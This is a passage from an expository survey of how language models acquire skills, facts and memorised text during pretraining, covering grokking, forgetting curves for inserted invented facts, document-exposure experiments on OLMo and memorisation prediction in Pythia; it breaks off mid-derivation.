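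The smooth loss curve doesn't show whether skills appear suddenly, because other theories predict one too. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), tasks have a similar spread of frequencies, but the model learns them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training. The paper proposes alternatives that also treat skills as separate units.

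### Grokking

Grokking is a different kind of sudden improvement. Power and colleagues (2022) described it in small networks that learned arithmetic-like tasks. A network might train on half the sums in a table until it gets them all right, yet fail on the other half. Much later, with its training loss already close to zero, it starts to answer the rest correctly.

Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from the abrupt learning in their experiments, where the training loss itself drops. In pretraining, a model sees most of its text only once or a few times, so the loss on each new batch is close to a test on unseen text. This means there is usually no long period in which the model has fitted its training data but can't generalise. Grokking in the strict sense would be most likely for material that recurs often enough for the model to memorise it before learning the general rule. A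 jump on a Pythia prompt isn't enough to show grokking without evidence that the model had already fitted similar examples.

### Predicting a skill before it appears

If a model has most of what a skill requires, a little extra training might bring the skill out early. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), by Snell and colleagues, uses this idea to forecast what future models will be able to do. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the size of the shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. By measuring the shift with several amounts of data, researchers can estimate how capable a model must be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

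Zhao and colleagues think this result suggests that smaller models may have the capacity for a skill but see too few examples of it during pretraining. Their experiments also complicate forecasting, because if success depends on the seed, a developer would need to predict, for each model size, both how likely a run is to succeed and how well a successful run performs. Under the quanta model, a developer could forecast a skill from how often it would help to predict the training text, but nobody has a reliable way to count that for most skills.

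### Stable order and random timing

Liu and colleagues found that ten models became competent at simple tasks in much the same order, which seems hard to square with large differences between seeds. The two are compatible if the usual gap between skills is larger than the random variation in each one's date. Suppose two skills have normally distributed dates with the same standard deviation, $\sigma$, and the average dates are $d$ apart. If the variations are independent, the chance that a run learns them in the usual order is

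$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 76% when the gap is one standard deviation and 98% when it is three. Copying would then nearly always come before multistep arithmetic, while two kinds of translation might often swap places.

The matrix task is the extreme case because every row selects three bits and matters equally often. There is no clear reason to learn one row first, and models trained with different seeds learned the rows in different orders. But skills in real text differ greatly in frequency and difficulty. Liu and colleagues also averaged over many questions for most tasks, which should reduce the variation that Baherwani and colleagues saw on single prompts.

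Random variation in timing may matter less for much of language than these prompts suggest. In the five GPT-2-style runs described earlier, the learning curves for individual tokens were very similar across seeds. Those tokens came from ordinary text, where much of the improvement comes from learning common words and phrases, while the Pythia prompts depended on particular attention patterns. Running the 91 tasks on all ten seeds of Pythia 410M would show how much of the learning order stays the same when only the seed changes.

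## Invented facts inserted into pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used invented facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* because well-known facts appear in the training text in countless wordings. (They are a different team from Chang, Tu and Bergen, who tracked learning curves for individual tokens.) Chang and Park's team took checkpoints of Ai2's first-generation OLMo models from about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens into training, and resumed pretraining on ordinary text with a few added passages about things that don't exist.

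### The passages and the probes

GPT-4 wrote 120 passages in the style of an encyclopedia. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, in which Prime Minister Zorgon and his deputy Calidus pass five healthcare bills and open embassies on two of Jupiter's moons. Training included 40 of the passages once, 40 ten times word for word, and 40 in ten different wordings each, with 100 updates between repeats. Each passage filled the start of one of the 2,048 sequences in a batch of about 4.2 million tokens. After 1,000 updates, training continued for another 1,500 on ordinary text alone.

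Each passage has 15 probes, sentences that end in a short target phrase. Each probe measures the log-probability that the model assigns to the target given the rest of the sentence.

| Probe | What it tests | Example, with the target in bold |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | A sentence taken from the passage | "… underwent significant political reform under **Zorgon's leadership**" |
| Semantic | The same sentence in other words | "… experienced substantial political transformation during **Zorgon's leadership**" |
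| Composition | Facts from several sentences | "… diplomacy with the moons of Jupiter … a formal agreement termed **the Mars–Ganymede Pact**" |

The composition probes vary in difficulty, and one nearly restates the sentence about the embassies. A model could also improve on many of them just by learning that "Zorgon" is a likely word in any sentence about Mars, so a small gain is weak evidence that it has learned a fact.

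### Effectivity and retainability

A batch keeps influencing the weights after its own update, because Adam uses a running average of recent gradients. Chang and colleagues therefore look for the highest log-probability within 50 updates of an exposure. By then the batch's weight in the average has shrunk to about half a per cent of its original size. Effectivity is the gain from just before the exposure to this peak. For probe $q$ and exposure $i$,

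$$\mathcal{E}(q,i) = \ell(q;\theta_{\text{peak},i}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_i})$$

where $\ell$ is the target's log-probability and $\theta_{t_i}$ stands for the weights just before the exposure.

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains $t$ updates after the last peak:

$$\mathcal{R}(q,t) = \frac{\ell(q;\theta_{\text{peak}+t}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{pre}})}{\ell(q;\theta_{\text{peak}}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{pre}})}$$

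Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model's weights before it first saw the passage. If the log-probability was −6 at the start, −3.5 at the last peak and −4.5 later, retainability is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. When the log-probability barely rose, the denominator is close to zero and the measure becomes erratic, so Chang and colleagues removed outliers before averaging.

### Small gains that add up

The log-probability of the targets jumped after each exposure, then fell back, but not all the way, so the next exposure raised it from a slightly higher level. Gains were largest on memorisation probes and smallest on composition probes. Verbatim repeats produced bigger jumps than paraphrases on all three types of probe, but by update 2,000 the model was at about the same level with either method. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the originals.

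The 7-billion-weight model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-weight model did at the same learning rate. Checkpoints taken after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining gained no more per exposure than those taken after 170 billion. The larger model's learning rate had fallen by almost two-thirds between those two points, which could have hidden an improvement, but the later checkpoints still gained no more when Chang and colleagues repeated the test with one constant rate. They infer that a model learns more facts in a longer run because it is exposed to more of them, more often, and not because it learns more from each exposure.

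Chang and colleagues measured probabilities and did not check whether the models could state the facts. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, came closer to testing this. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, including 26 million tokens (about 0.01%) of text about fictional entities. Every 1,000 updates, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the invented facts and adjusted how often they would appear next. By the end, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about them. In the same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk tracked three ordinary batches. The model's fit to each batch rose sharply after training on it, then most of the gain disappeared.

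### The forgetting curve

Plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates since the last peak, average retainability falls in roughly a straight line. Between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ the change is

$$\mathcal{R}(t_2) - \mathcal{R}(t_1) \approx -a\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

where $a$ is the decay constant. The paper writes only "log", but its numbers make sense only in base ten. For verbatim repeats in the middle 7-billion-weight checkpoint, the memorisation line reaches zero at a value of 11.02 on the scale of log tokens. In base ten that is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 updates. With natural logarithms it would be about 61,000 tokens, less than a single batch.

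The decay constant in that case is 0.25, so each tenfold increase in updates costs 25 percentage points of the original gain:

| Updates since the last peak | Share of the gain left, on the fitted line |
|---|---|
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 25,000 | 0% |

Half of the gain disappears within about 250 updates, and the rest fades more and more slowly. The last two rows are extrapolations, because measurements stopped about 1,500 updates after the final exposure.

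A straight line against log time is logarithmic decay, although Chang and colleagues call this relationship a power law. A power law has the form $\mathcal{R} = c\,t^{-b}$, which is a straight line only if both axes are logarithmic, and it never reaches zero. The two are hard to tell apart over a short period. A power law that agrees with the line above at 10 and 1,000 updates stays within 6 points of it between them, but at 25,000 updates it would still have 19% of the gain left.

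### Repeats, paraphrases and batch size

Chang and colleagues report that verbatim repeats fade faster than paraphrases, and they offer this as a reason why removing duplicate text from training data helps models. The decay constants for the 7-billion-weight model mostly agree:

| Probe | Exposures | 170 billion | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Verbatim | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
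| Memorisation | Paraphrased | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Semantic | Verbatim | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Semantic | Paraphrased | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Composition | Verbatim | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Composition | Paraphrased | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The effect is not very robust. It was absent in the middle checkpoint of the 1-billion-weight model, where paraphrases faded as fast or slightly faster, and it disappeared in the 7-billion-weight model with smaller batches. But *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) later found a similar pattern. As a model went on to learn other facts, those it had learned from one repeated statement faded more than those it had learned from varied examples. Part of the reason may be that larger gains leave more to lose. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that concepts a model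 learned more strongly also tended to be forgotten more. Wording can also affect the gain itself. *FictionalQA* (2025), which used another set of invented documents, found that the most succinct statement of a fact was not necessarily the quickest way to teach it.

Chang and colleagues found that models gained more per exposure with a batch of 128 sequences than with one of 2,048, where a single passage makes up one-sixteenth as much of the gradient. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) similarly found that Pythia could reproduce less text after one exposure when the batch was larger. Even with 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-weight model reproduced only about 12 tokens.

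However, the gains faded sooner with small batches. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the decay constant for memorising verbatim repeats rose from 0.25 to 0.31, and the gains were estimated to disappear completely after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. Most of this 37-fold drop comes from having fewer tokens in each update, since the estimate counted in updates fell only from 25,000 to about 11,000. At the 170-billion-token checkpoint, the estimate in updates rose from about 24,000 to 33,000.

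Tokens are the more relevant unit for a fact that appears at a fixed rate in the text, so the results favour large batches for keeping rare facts. But Chang and colleagues left the learning rate unchanged when they cut the batch size, and restarted the optimiser's running averages. Developers usually lower the learning rate for smaller batches, which would probably slow the forgetting.

### The learnability threshold

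If a model loses the gain from one exposure to a fact before the next, the gains never accumulate. Chang and colleagues propose a learnability threshold, the longest interval between exposures at which gains can still accumulate. A model would never learn a fact that appears at longer intervals, however long it trained. This might explain why language models are poor at obscure facts.

A simplified calculation shows what the idea implies. Suppose each exposure adds the same gain, $g$, and each gain fades along the fitted line independently of the others. Just before the next exposure, a fact that appears every $s$ tokens has accumulated

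$$G = g \sum_{k=1}^{\lfloor \tau/s \rfloor} a\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{ks}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the number of tokens after which a gain is gone. With $a = 0.25$ and $\tau$ = 105 billion, a fact that appears every billion tokens builds up to about $11g$. At one appearance every 10 billion tokens, the total is only $0.9g$, and at every 50 billion it is $0.09g$. Beyond 105 billion it is zero. So a fact could be well inside the threshold and still never become likely enough for the model to state it.

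The threshold assumes that the fitted line reaches zero, which nobody has observed. For the 7-billion-weight model, the estimates range from 72 billion tokens to over 1.1 trillion, but forgetting was observed over only about 6 billion, so the estimates extend the line to between 12 and 180 times the length of the data. If forgetting followed the power law above instead, there would be no threshold. Ten exposures 200 billion tokens apart would leave a total of about $1.2g$, and that total would keep growing. Chang and colleagues caution that the true threshold may differ from their estimates, because related or conflicting facts in the training text would change it.

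A model can also lose the ability to answer questions about a fact long before the fact's retainability falls to zero. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, facts learned from repeated statements still had about 69% of their gain in log-probability when the model could no longer answer any question about them. It usually answered with the newest fact instead.

Other experiments support the idea that rare facts are hard to accumulate, but don't settle whether there is such a threshold. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same texts the same number of times into runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models memorised the texts less well in the longer runs, where the copies were further apart. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that trained further on documents about people, places and other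 entities made little or no lasting progress on the entities that had been rare in pretraining.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharp cutoff in how well models recall invented biographies mixed into web text in varying proportions. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to climb only when the share rose above 30%.

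Those 3,000 appearances were on average 170 million tokens apart, hundreds of times more frequent than the threshold estimated for OLMo. Forgetting between exposures might still be part of the cause in such a small model, but Gu and colleagues argue instead that a small model can't store everything. Training uses its limited capacity for whatever reduces the loss most, so a biography has to appear often enough to compete with the web text. If so, a larger model should learn the same biographies at a lower frequency, and they observed this.

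### Knowledge entropy and later checkpoints

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that models do become worse learners late in pretraining. Their explanation concerns the feed-forward part of each layer, which can be written as

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i(x)\, v_i$$

The $v_i$ are fixed vectors that act as a store of memories, and the coefficient $c_i(x)$ sets how much each one contributes for input $x$. To get the knowledge entropy, Kim and colleagues average the size of each coefficient over many tokens, rescale the averages in each layer so that they sum to 1, and compute

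$$H = -\sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the rescaled average. $H$ is high when a model draws on all its memory vectors about equally. The gradient for a vector is proportional to its coefficient, so if a model relies on fewer vectors, new facts go mostly into those few and overwrite what was there.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily during the training of both OLMo sizes. In the 1-billion-weight model it fell only slightly, from about 143.9 to 143.3, but entropy is logarithmic, so a drop of 0.6 in a single layer would nearly halve the number of vectors that layer effectively uses. Entropy fell most in the last layer.

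To test the effect on learning, Kim and colleagues trained several checkpoints further on 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts. They added 130 fictional passages, adapted from the ones by Chang and colleagues, and measured the percentage improvement in the probes' average log-probability at the end. The results for the 1-billion-weight model depend heavily on the learning rate:

| Checkpoint (updates) | Approximate tokens | Gain at a rate of 0.0004 | Gain at a rate of 0.0001 |
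|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 0.5 trillion | 25.2% | 21.6% |
| 369,000 | 1.5 trillion | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| 554,000 | 2.3 trillion | 21.4% | 23.7% |
| 738,000 | 3.1 trillion | 18.8% | 22.6% |

This conflicts with the earlier finding much less than it seems to. Chang and colleagues stopped at 1.5 trillion tokens, and Kim and colleagues also found almost no change up to that point. The decline comes later, and only at the higher learning rate. That rate is close to the one OLMo used early in its training, so it was a sudden increase for a checkpoint whose rate had long been falling. Kim and colleagues also measured what was left at the end instead of the immediate gain. Late checkpoints might therefore learn a new fact as easily as earlier ones but lose more of it under large updates.

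Kim and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism directly. In the final checkpoint, scaling up the weights that control the least active half of the memory vectors improved both learning and retention, and scaling them down made both worse. This is better evidence than the correlation of 0.94 between knowledge entropy and learning, since almost anything that declines steadily over training would correlate with learning. But the altered model learned less than an ordinary mid-training checkpoint with similar knowledge entropy, and the same change made earlier checkpoints worse, so fewer active vectors can be only part of the explanation.

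During the first 170 billion tokens of training, models seem to get better at storing text. Huang and colleagues inserted new passages into Pythia's training at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 updates, and later checkpoints memorised longer stretches word for word. The 80,000th update is about 168 billion tokens into training, roughly where the experiments on OLMo begin. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-weight model on real facts and found that it acquired the most in the final interval of training, when the learning rate was lowest. That result is hard to reconcile with a general loss of the ability to learn, though the model may have been gradually learning a real fact long before it first answers correctly.

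## Real documents and facts followed through training

Invented passages make forgetting easy to measure because their details, such as the name Prime Minister Zorgon, appear nowhere else in the training text. Before a model is trained on a real document, it has usually been trained on something similar, so a rise in the document's log-probability could have several causes. Banaei and colleagues separated those causes by training the same model with and without the documents.

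### The effect of reading a document once

In their re-run of OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, described earlier, the researchers inserted research papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The inserted text made up 0.135% of the total. To form pairs of similar difficulty, they ranked documents of similar length by how well the model predicted them before mid-training and paired neighbours in the ranking. They then inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, and left the other out.

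A document's gain is the difference between its average log-probability per token in the re-run and in Ai2's original run:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{re-run}}(d) - L_{\text{original}}(d)$$

The effect of exposure is the average difference between the gain of the inserted document and the gain of its partner, over $N$ pairs:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(d_i^{\text{in}}) - \tau(d_i^{\text{out}})\big]$$

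The partner is necessary because research papers that the model never trained on also gained 0.042 nats per token. Papers supplied 90% of the inserted tokens. Uninserted Wikipedia pages gained only 0.011 nats per token, and uninserted StackExchange posts gained 0.007. Anyone who compared 13 uninserted papers with uninserted StackExchange posts would wrongly conclude more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers.

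For the 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once, the effect was 0.0221 nats per token, so each token became about 2% more likely on average ($e^{0.0221} \approx 1.022$). The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

The effect varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.031, so it is much easier to detect in a group than in a single document. Thirteen matched pairs give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. But when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of the uninserted documents, the test catches only 3.8% of the inserted ones, even with Ai2's original run for comparison. Short, formulaic texts are an exception. With a threshold set for StackExchange posts alone, the test caught 52% of the inserted ones. In a copyright dispute, this kind of evidence could support a claim about a collection much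 better than a claim about one book.

Much of the effect depended on testing the model on text in the same format as the inserted papers. When the researchers inserted papers as LaTeX source and tested the model on text extracted from the PDFs, the effect was only about 35% as large, though the estimate is imprecise.

### Forgetting that the final checkpoint hides

At the end of mid-training, documents from early in the stage had gained about as much as documents from late in it. The natural conclusion is that the model forgot almost nothing over tens of billions of tokens. The intermediate checkpoints show that this is wrong:

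| When the model read the document | Highest measured effect | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 updates | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Early documents had a large effect because the learning rate was high, but the model lost most of it over some 20,000 more updates. The learning rate was close to zero for late documents, so their effect was small, but the model kept most of it because little training remained. These differences nearly cancel, so you can't tell from the final checkpoint alone whether a document had a large effect that mostly faded or a small one that mostly lasted.

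Both runs read the same text after the inserted document, apart from other insertions, so the fading isn't caused by the original run catching up. Across all documents, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

These shares are upper limits, because the checkpoints were too far apart to capture the true peaks. The peaks may have been much higher, since the invented facts lost half of their gain within a few hundred updates. The cancellation also depends on the learning rate schedule. With a constant learning rate, early documents should end with a smaller effect than late ones. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of a document's position in the data, because the two changed together.

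### Repeated exposure and post-training

Banaei and colleagues inserted some research papers up to 32 times:

| Exposures | Effect in nats per token | Increase in each token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 17% |
| 16 | 0.328 | 39% |
| 32 | 0.726 | 107% |

The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. This makes sense if the effects of separate copies add up, since each copy had about the same effect at the end of the run wherever it appeared. Four copies placed within 1% of the run left an effect of 0.076, nearly the same as four copies spread through it. Each figure for repeated papers is based on only 40 to 100 pairs. The stage was also too short to test the learnability threshold, which Chang and colleagues put at 72 billion tokens or more for their larger model.

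Detection also improved with repetition. At eight exposures, a threshold that flagged about 1% of the papers that had not been inserted flagged 79% of those that had, compared with 6% at one exposure.

The researchers then put both models through Ai2's post-training recipe, with the same data in the same order. The average effect of documents inserted once fell to 70% of its size before post-training after supervised fine-tuning, rose to 90% after preference tuning, and was 89% after reinforcement learning. Post-training therefore doesn't erase the effect of documents seen earlier, at least in this model.

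The effect probably rebounded during preference tuning because this stage magnified differences between the two models in general, not because the model recovered lost memories. The spread between pairs grew even more than the average effect did. Relative to that spread, 77% of the original effect was left at the end. The documents with the largest effects also changed, with a correlation of only 0.32 between a pair's effect before and after post-training.

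### Real facts and how often they occur

Unlike a document, which is a fixed piece of text, a fact can appear anywhere and in many forms. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted documents to study how a fact's frequency relates to a model's recall of it. But simple searches miss many mentions because names vary. An article about the Buffalo Bills may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team".

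For *LMEnt*, researchers mainly at Tel Aviv University labelled mentions throughout English Wikipedia with the person, place or thing each refers to. They then trained models with up to a billion weights on the text. The labels were not in the training text, but the researchers could use them to look up which facts were in each batch. They defined a fact as a pair, such as a country and its capital, and a fact's frequency as the number of passages that mention both.

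The models correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many obscure subjects, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page or the number of passages that mentioned the subject or the answer separately. Larger models were better at facts found in at least 100 passages but hardly any better at rarer ones.

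To see when the largest model learned each fact, the researchers tested it every 20,000 updates, or about 650 million tokens. They counted a fact as learned if the model's answer went from wrong to right between two tests, and as forgotten if it went from right to wrong. Both learning and forgetting were more common for facts with more joint mentions. The model still learned 8% of facts with 1 to 10 joint mentions, and it forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000.

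The model forgot a higher percentage of the frequent facts, but it had also learned more of them, so it had more to forget. The percentages appear to cover all facts in each group, including those the model never learned. A small change in probability can also flip the model's answer on a borderline fact between right and wrong, so some of this forgetting may be noise.

The OLMo 2 1B experiment suggests why this model learned the most facts in the last interval. If a single exposure also has little immediate effect here when the learning rate is low, the late improvement probably comes more from the model no longer overwriting facts it had already partly learned than from the last few exposures.

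Wording may matter as well as frequency. Among facts whose two parts were mentioned together more than 10 times, the model was more often right about those whose passages named both parts instead of using pronouns or descriptions such as "the 47th president". The difference was largest for the most frequent facts. This is only a correlation, and the researchers suggest testing whether wording is the cause by replacing pronouns with names in the training text.

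They also tested how easily a false statement could override the model's answers, using prompts like "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". After 10,000 updates, the model repeated the false answer 58% to 78% of the time. Later in training, it was harder to mislead when the subject and the true answer had often appeared together. Facts that had flipped between right and wrong during training were easier to override, so facts that are all scored "correct" at the end can still differ greatly in how well the model knows them.

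### Which parts of the model support recall

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed 160 facts through 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens, and compared those checkpoints with the finished model at 2.7 trillion. Accuracy first reached 80% after about 105 billion tokens when the answer was a place, language or sport, but only after about 290 billion when it was a person, such as a film's director.

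They suggest that names are harder because there are more well-known people to choose from. A simpler explanation, supported by their own counts, is that the subjects and answers in the second group appeared less often in the training text, about 2,000 times each on average, compared with 92,000 in the first. The model often had the right person among its ten most likely answers before it ranked that person first.

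This study can't show permanent forgetting. The researchers chose only facts that the finished model answers with more than 75% confidence, which excludes any fact the model learned and then lost for good.

To find the parts involved, Hakimi and colleagues traced which attention heads and feed-forward layers contributed to each predicted token. They called a head general if it contributed to more than 10% of the tokens across all the test sentences, and answer-specific if it qualified only through the answer to a particular fact. The number of heads with any role rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024:

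| Kind of head | First checkpoint | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to one type of fact | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to one answer | 11 | 99 |

General heads mostly kept their role, while answer-specific heads changed often. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of answer-specific heads at two checkpoints, their overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 for identical sets. Between the last intermediate checkpoint and the finished model, it was only 0.2. That sounds like constant turnover, but 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate those two models.

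The feed-forward layers looked much more stable. All 32 contributed throughout, and many shifted from a general role to one tied to a type of fact around the time accuracy passed 80%. Some of the stability comes from the method, which treats each feed-forward layer as one unit even though it contains thousands of neurons. The researchers also used a much higher threshold for these layers. They didn't remove any components to test their importance, so the results show which parts were active during recall but not where the model stored each fact.

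### Predicting which passages a model will memorise

Before an expensive training run, developers would like to know whether the model will memorise something sensitive, such as a person's address. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this can be predicted from a smaller or partly trained model. It counts a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly.

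Two measures describe the quality of the warning. Precision is the share of passages memorised by the test model that the full model also memorised. Recall, in this statistical sense, is the share of passages memorised by the full model that the test model had already memorised. The full model here is Pythia 12B:

| Test model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, fully trained | 96% | 20% |
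| Pythia 1.4B, fully trained | 93% | 55% |
| Pythia 6.9B, fully trained | 88% | 80% |
| Pythia 12B, 16% of the way through | 92% | 50% |
| Pythia 12B, 58% of the way through | 91% | 71% |
| Pythia 12B, 86% of the way through | 94% | 92% |

If the test model has memorised a passage, the full model almost certainly will too. But a developer worried about leaks needs to know that the full model won't memorise passages the test model didn't, and the 1.4-billion-weight model missed 45% of the passages that the largest model memorised. Waiting until the full run is 86% complete gives a better warning, but by then the developer has spent most of the money. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the partly trained models because of a coding error, since corrected.

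Later evidence suggests that exact reproduction is too strict a warning sign. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed 128 passages through Pythia's training. The finished model had memorised half of them. In Pythia 1B, the loss on memorised passages that occur more than five times in the training data fell below the loss on comparison passages by update 256. For memorised passages that occur five times or fewer, this happened by update 1,000. Both updates are in the first 1% of training, long before the model could reproduce most of the passages.

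To explain the difference between repeated and rare passages, they estimated how much each source of training changes the loss on a passage:

$$\Delta \ell = -\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(g,u)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the update, and $u$ is the part of the update that comes from one source. Training subtracts $u$ from the weights, so a positive cosine means the update helps the model predict the passage, and a negative one means it makes the model forget the passage. Updates from the passage itself had a higher cosine for memorised passages than for comparison passages. Updates from other text made the model forget frequently repeated passages but had almost no effect on rare ones. This could explain why the model needs many copies of some passages to keep them and only a few copies of others.

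By update 10,000, 7% of the way through training, a simple classifier using only the loss could predict which passages Pythia 1B would memorise with 84% accuracy. Adding measures based on the formula raised this to 91%. For Pythia 6.9B, the same measures raised accuracy from 77% to 88%.

Those figures don't show that the classifier would solve the developer's problem, because half of the test passages were memorised. If only one passage in a hundred were memorised and the classifier had the same error rate on both kinds, about nine in ten of its warnings would be false alarms. Eichin and colleagues call their test a proof of concept and say that computing the measures for a whole training set is infeasible. They also couldn't reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages on the original list of memorised ones, probably because of small numerical differences between computers, so the "memorised" label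 is somewhat unreliable.

In *Position* (2026), Biderman and other researchers still list predicting memorisation as an open problem. They cite evidence that models absorb text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, but also that memorisation scores jump at the end. Both results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that a passage's position in Pythia's training order did not affect whether the model memorised it.

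The findings may conflict partly because the studies use different measures. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports a link between the order in which Pythia was trained on passages and the probability it gave them, even after 70,000 further updates. The link is almost certainly not due to chance ($p \approx 2\times10^{-66}$), but with 40,000 passages, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09. A trend that weak could easily go unnoticed in a count of passages reproduced word for word.

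## Synthetic biographies and the plateau before recall

In the experiments so far, invented facts were a tiny part of a much larger amount of ordinary text. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models only on invented biographies. This let them calculate how well a model would do if it knew nothing about any individual. Their models stayed at exactly that level for a long stretch of training before they began to recall anyone's details.

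### The no-knowledge baseline

The main runs trained a transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. A program picks the values independently, so a model can't deduce one from another.

For each of a person's six attributes, the program chooses a pattern and writes a sentence, such as "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". It then shuffles the six sentences to make a biography. For each person, training uses 20 of the 25 patterns per attribute and the test uses the other five. The model has seen those five in other people's biographies, so unfamiliar wording probably isn't the reason for a wrong answer. Training runs for 16,000 updates of 128 biographies each, so each person appears about 32 times.

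A model that knows only which values are possible, and how common each one is, can't get its loss below a fixed level, the no-knowledge baseline. If attribute $a$ has $K_a$ equally likely values, the baseline is

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{a=1}^{6} \ln K_a$$

There are 800 cities (for both birthplace and current city), 200 universities, 100 majors, 500 companies and about 74,400 dates, which gives

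$$L_0 \approx \frac{2\ln 800 + \ln 200 + \ln 100 + \ln 500 + \ln 74{,}400}{6} \approx 6.8 \text{ nats per attribute}$$

If the loss on these test sentences falls below 6.8 nats, the model must know something about particular people.

### Three phases

The loss first drops quickly to the baseline, as the model learns which majors exist and that they follow "holds a degree in". The loss then stays there for a long time, and the model gets almost no attributes right. Finally, the loss falls again and accuracy climbs as the model learns which facts belong to whom. At about the same point, the model starts to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data.

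Zucchet and colleagues varied the population from 4,000 to 256,000 people and found that the plateau lengthened almost in proportion. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so the plateau must have ended after roughly the same number of appearances per person, whatever the population size. This fits the statistical explanation that the model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the facts go with the name. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, and in models with up to 400 million weights.

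Other artificial recall tasks produce similar stages, as *Facts in Stats* (2025) and *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) report. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes a plateau in Pythia models trained on biographies. During that plateau, a model tended to give similar answers to prompts with the same wording, which suggests that it relied on the wording and mostly ignored the person's name.

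### The route from a name to a fact

Earlier research on trained models suggests how a transformer completes "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in":

1. An early attention layer gathers "James" and "Frida" into the vector at "Zhu", which then represents the full name.
2. The feed-forward layers work like a lookup table. They respond to that name by adding the person's facts to the residual stream at "Zhu".
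3. At the word "in", a late attention layer looks back to "Zhu" and picks out the major, which raises the score of "Statistics".

The lookup table can improve only if errors made at "in" reach the vector at "Zhu". If a head at "in" gives position $j$ the attention weight $\alpha_j$, it outputs $\sum_j \alpha_j W x_j$, where $x_j$ is the vector at that position and $W$ is a matrix of weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to this output. Leaving out the part that adjusts the attention weights themselves, the gradient that flows back through the head to position $j$ is

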